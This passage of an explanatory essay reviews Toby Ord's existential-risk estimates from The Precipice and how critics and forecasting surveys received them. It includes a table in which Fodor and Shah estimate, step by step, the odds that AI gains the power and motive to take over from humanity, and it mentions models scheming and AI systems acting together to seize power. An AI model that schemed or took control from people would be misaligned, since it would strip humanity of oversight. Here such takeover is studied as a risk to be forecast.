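The two forecasts are of slightly different events, since an AI could be more intelligent than humanity before it had doubled the pace of science. But the comparison does not assume that humanity will keep developing AI without pause. Ord told 80,000 Hours that forecasters should predict when these systems will exist, rather than when they could, and he lists a moratorium as one reason they might arrive late.

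It is harder to say whether he would still put the chance of losing control at 20%. Models know a great deal about human values and reason in readable English, which supports a lower number, as does progress gradual enough for people to correct mistakes. Scheming by models and the race between companies support a higher one, as does the earlier arrival of advanced AI, which leaves less time to prepare. Even an estimate of 18% would be within the factor of 3 that he allowed in the book, and it would still round to 1 in 10 on the scale he described in 2024.

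## How were the estimates received, and what do critics and other forecasters say?

*The Precipice* came out early in the Covid-19 pandemic, which kept Ord from touring to promote it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed it, had expected an alarmist book but found that Ord repeatedly rebutted bad arguments for worrying. Alexander lowered his own estimate of the risk after reading it. He usually distrusts very small probabilities, because the chance that a forecaster has used the wrong model is often larger than the probability itself. He thought Ord had allowed for this and accepted the book's statistics at face value, though he found the discussion of pandemics rushed.

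The book also reached politicians. Boris Johnson (2021), then Britain's prime minister, quoted Ord's remark that humanity is "just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble" in *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*. Johnson was calling for action on climate change and gave none of Ord's figures. He mentioned AI only as a way to improve food production. The Australian politician Andrew Leigh cited Ord's 1 in 6 estimate in a speech in Melbourne. Few people seem to have written about Ord's conversation with Harris, and the critics respond to the book.

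### Probabilities without a track record

*Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), an article by a data scientist, points out that nobody can check Ord's figures the way they can check a weather forecaster's. If a forecaster gives a 1 in 6 chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about one in six of them, but humanity can only end once. Asteroid risk is the easiest to check, since the Moon's surface records past impacts. A 2022 calculation put the chance of an extinction-level strike in the next century at about 1 in 300 million, while Ord gives 1 in 1 million for any existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet. The article concludes that Ord's numbers are best read as a ranking of the dangers. It adds that 1 in 6 has the right psychological effect, since people might ignore 1 in 100 and dismiss 1 in 3 as raving.

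The point about calibration is correct, but Ord's credences include the relative sizes of the risks as well as their order. Someone who gives AI 1 in 10 and climate change 1 in 1,000 thinks an AI catastrophe is a hundred times as likely as a climate one, and has reason to divide money and effort differently from someone who thinks it is twice as likely.

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird welcomed the table but worried that readers would anchor on it, starting from Ord's numbers and adjusting too little. He admitted that Ord's views had moved his own a good deal. He also thought a factor of 3 was a surprisingly narrow margin for such a subject. Although the true risk from AI cannot be a hundred times higher than 1 in 10, it could be a hundred times lower.

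Some evidence suggests that such estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about extinction, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates by six orders of magnitude, as a commenter on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted. An institute employee replied that experts and practised forecasters were probably less affected, but did not cite a test of this.

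Anchoring also makes agreement between estimates harder to interpret. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 models a survey question about AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their answer matches Ord's figure, but the models learn from what people write, including the debate about AI risk, so the match is hardly independent confirmation.

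Ord agrees that his numbers are neither objective nor precise, and offers them as a guide to the right order of magnitude. In the book he says that the gap between his estimate of the risk from AI and a sceptic's 1 in 100 is small in terms of evidence, and that either figure would make AI "a key global priority". He told Wiblin the same about an estimate of 2%.

The practical half of this reply is stronger. Moving from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 takes an elevenfold shift in the odds, twice the shift needed to reach 2%, and that is hard to justify with so little evidence. But if the risk from AI were 1 in 100 and Ord's other estimates stayed the same, the total existential risk would still be about 1 in 10. The reply is less effective against the view that the risk from AI is far below 1 in 100.

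### Is the AI figure too high?

James Fodor, who reviewed the book critically in 2020, put the risk from AI at 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's estimate. He got this figure by multiplying four guesses. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with his own guesses for the same steps.

| Step | Fodor | Shah |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AI that outperforms people at essentially everything within a century | 50% | 80% |
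| It gains the power to take over from humanity | 10% | 5% |
| It has a reason to do so | 10% | 30% |
| It causes extinction or keeps control permanently | 10% | 99% |
| **All four** | **0.05%** | **about 1.2%** |

Fodor accepts Ord's estimate of an even chance that such AI will arrive, though he doubts that AI researchers are qualified to predict it. He rejects the other three premises. He argues that dictators gained power by inspiring loyalty and fear, which would be hard for an AI without a body, and that an AI's human agents might seize power for themselves. He also objects to Ord's assumption that the AI would maximise reward. Fodor expects people to simulate a human brain before they can design a general AI from scratch, and thinks they could teach the simulated brain values much as they teach children. He also thinks an AI's goals could change after it took over, so humanity's loss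 of control might not be permanent.

Shah answered that an AI could deal with people through a laptop screen, as people were doing with each other during the pandemic. He also thought an AI misaligned enough to subjugate humanity was very unlikely to relent. This disagreement affects the result most, since using Shah's 99% in the final row raises Fodor's own estimate tenfold, to 0.5%. Shah thought it more plausible that many AI systems would take power by acting together, and for that scenario he reached about 8%, close to Ord's figure.

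Fodor warns readers not to take his numbers very seriously, but he defends his method, which shows where he and Ord disagree. Part of his case is weaker now because language models, rather than simulated brains, became the leading form of AI, and they can hold a conversation without a body. The same change also weakened Ord's original scenario, as Ord acknowledged in 2024.

Fodor cut Ord's figure for engineered pandemics further, to 1 in 500,000. To leave fewer than 7,000 survivors, a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity. Ebola, the deadliest disease he knew of that passes readily between people, kills about 90% of those infected. If Fodor's two figures replace Ord's and the risks are independent, the total falls from about 1 in 6 to about 1 in 18. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" categories, which Fodor does not examine and which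 Aird found surprisingly high.

A much larger exercise also produced estimates below Ord's. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. Participants argued in teams and could earn money for good forecasts and persuasive reasoning. Because outcomes for 2100 couldn't be checked in time, the institute rewarded long-range forecasters for predicting what the other participants would say. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts.

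The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, counting any fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. The median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts with the institute, cautions that these forecasts are not directly comparable with Ord's, because his estimate covers a broader outcome and a later date. Some superforecasters argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. This is a good argument against extinction, but Ord's scenario requires only a permanent loss of control.

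The difference in definitions cannot explain the whole gap. In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them for the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts, gave 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It concluded in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts 24.6%. One of the four outcomes was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a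 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

This does not show that the experts are right about extinction. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and a participant's accuracy had no clear relation to their views on long-term risk. The result does count against low estimates that rest on slow AI progress, but slow progress was only part of the superforecasters' reasoning. In a follow-up survey, most of them still thought extinction very unlikely when assuming that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, their median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

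More recent forecasts also vary with the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of a panel survey from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

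### Is it too low?

Readers on LessWrong, an online forum where many members worry about AI, have discussed why Ord's figure was not higher. The passages they quoted from the book partly explain why. In one, Ord gives such AI an even chance of arriving at all, which lowers his estimate of the risk, though his 2026 forecast mostly removes this discount. He also acknowledged that some colleagues gave higher figures, and his factor of 3 uncertainty allows for a risk of 30%.

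People who work on these risks do tend to give higher numbers. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%, with a range from 5% to 95%.

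The question did not mention AI, so the answers should be compared with Ord's total of 1 in 6, which is not far below the median. Some respondents also thought that humanity could permanently lose power without losing what it values, an outcome that Ord might not count as an existential catastrophe. The respondents had largely decided already that the danger was worth devoting their careers to. One commenter guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

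Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed a broader group, 2,778 AI researchers, in October 2023 and published the full results in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The researchers also gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, whereas respondents a year earlier had put that date at 2060. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, repeated it in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed those results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

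One version of the 2023 question asked for the chance of AI causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer was 5%, and the mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Ord's 10% lies between the two. Before a Harvard event on the subject, attendees answered an adapted version of the question, and their mean answer was 50.5%. The wording differed slightly, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend.

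| Who | When | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Next 100 years | 10% |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from any cause | Next 100 years | About 17% |
| Fodor | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Next 100 years | 0.05% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI reduces the population below 5,000 | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
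| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI reduces the population below 5,000 | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 59 summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Experts on the institute's panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

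### Does a high risk weaken the case for protecting the far future?

Much of the case for reducing existential risk depends on how long and how good humanity's future could be. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that if the risk is as high as Ord thinks, and stays high, that future is probably short, so preventing a catastrophe now would save less.

If the risk is *r* in every century, humanity can expect to survive (1 − *r*)/*r* full centuries, which is five if *r* is 1 in 6. If people removed all the risk in this century but none in later ones, humanity would be certain to survive this century and could expect five more, a gain of one century. If the risk were 1 in 100, the same effort would also gain one century, raising the expected number from 99 to 100. A higher risk makes humanity more likely to need saving but shortens the future that is saved, and the two effects cancel exactly.

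If Thorstad is right, supporters of Ord's view cannot claim both that the risk will stay high and that the future has the value of millions of years. Even halving the risk in every century would raise the number of centuries humanity can expect to survive only from five to eleven. A century in the lives of billions of people is still worth a great deal, however, and Ord has arguments that do not depend on the distant future, including that earlier generations kept the world safe for us and we should do the same for those who follow.

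Ord's answer is that the risk need not stay high, because humanity can reach existential security. If the risk fell to 1 in 10,000 per century, his estimate for natural hazards, humanity could expect to survive about 10,000 more centuries. The benefit of removing this century's risk then depends on how soon that happens and how far the risk falls:

| What happens to the 1 in 6 risk | Expected gain from removing this century's risk |
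|---|---|
| It never falls | 1 century |
| It falls to 1 in 100 after this century | About 17 centuries |
| It falls to 1 in 10,000 after this century | About 1,700 centuries |
| It falls to 1 in 10,000 after five centuries, counting this one | About 800 centuries |
| It falls to 1 in 10,000 after twenty centuries, counting this one | About 50 centuries |

So the answer works only if the risk falls by a very large factor fairly soon, and then stays low for thousands of centuries despite wars, changes of government and technologies not yet imagined. Ord observes that humanity cannot survive a risk of 1 in 6 for long, but this does not show that the risk will fall and stay low, because the dangerous period could also end in catastrophe.

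In 2024, Ord described how humanity might reduce existential risk, first by dealing with the immediate dangers and then by building norms, treaties and institutions to keep new ones under control. He thought substantial progress was possible over decades. He was encouraged that the UN had begun to treat existential risk as a priority and that two British prime ministers had taken up the subject, although the speech by one of them, Boris Johnson, was about the climate.

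A better reason for hope is that some of the danger may come from a single transition. If humanity builds AI more capable than itself and keeps control, it will have survived what Ord considers the largest risk of the century. Humanity would still have to keep control of every later system, or find a way to prevent any of them from taking control.
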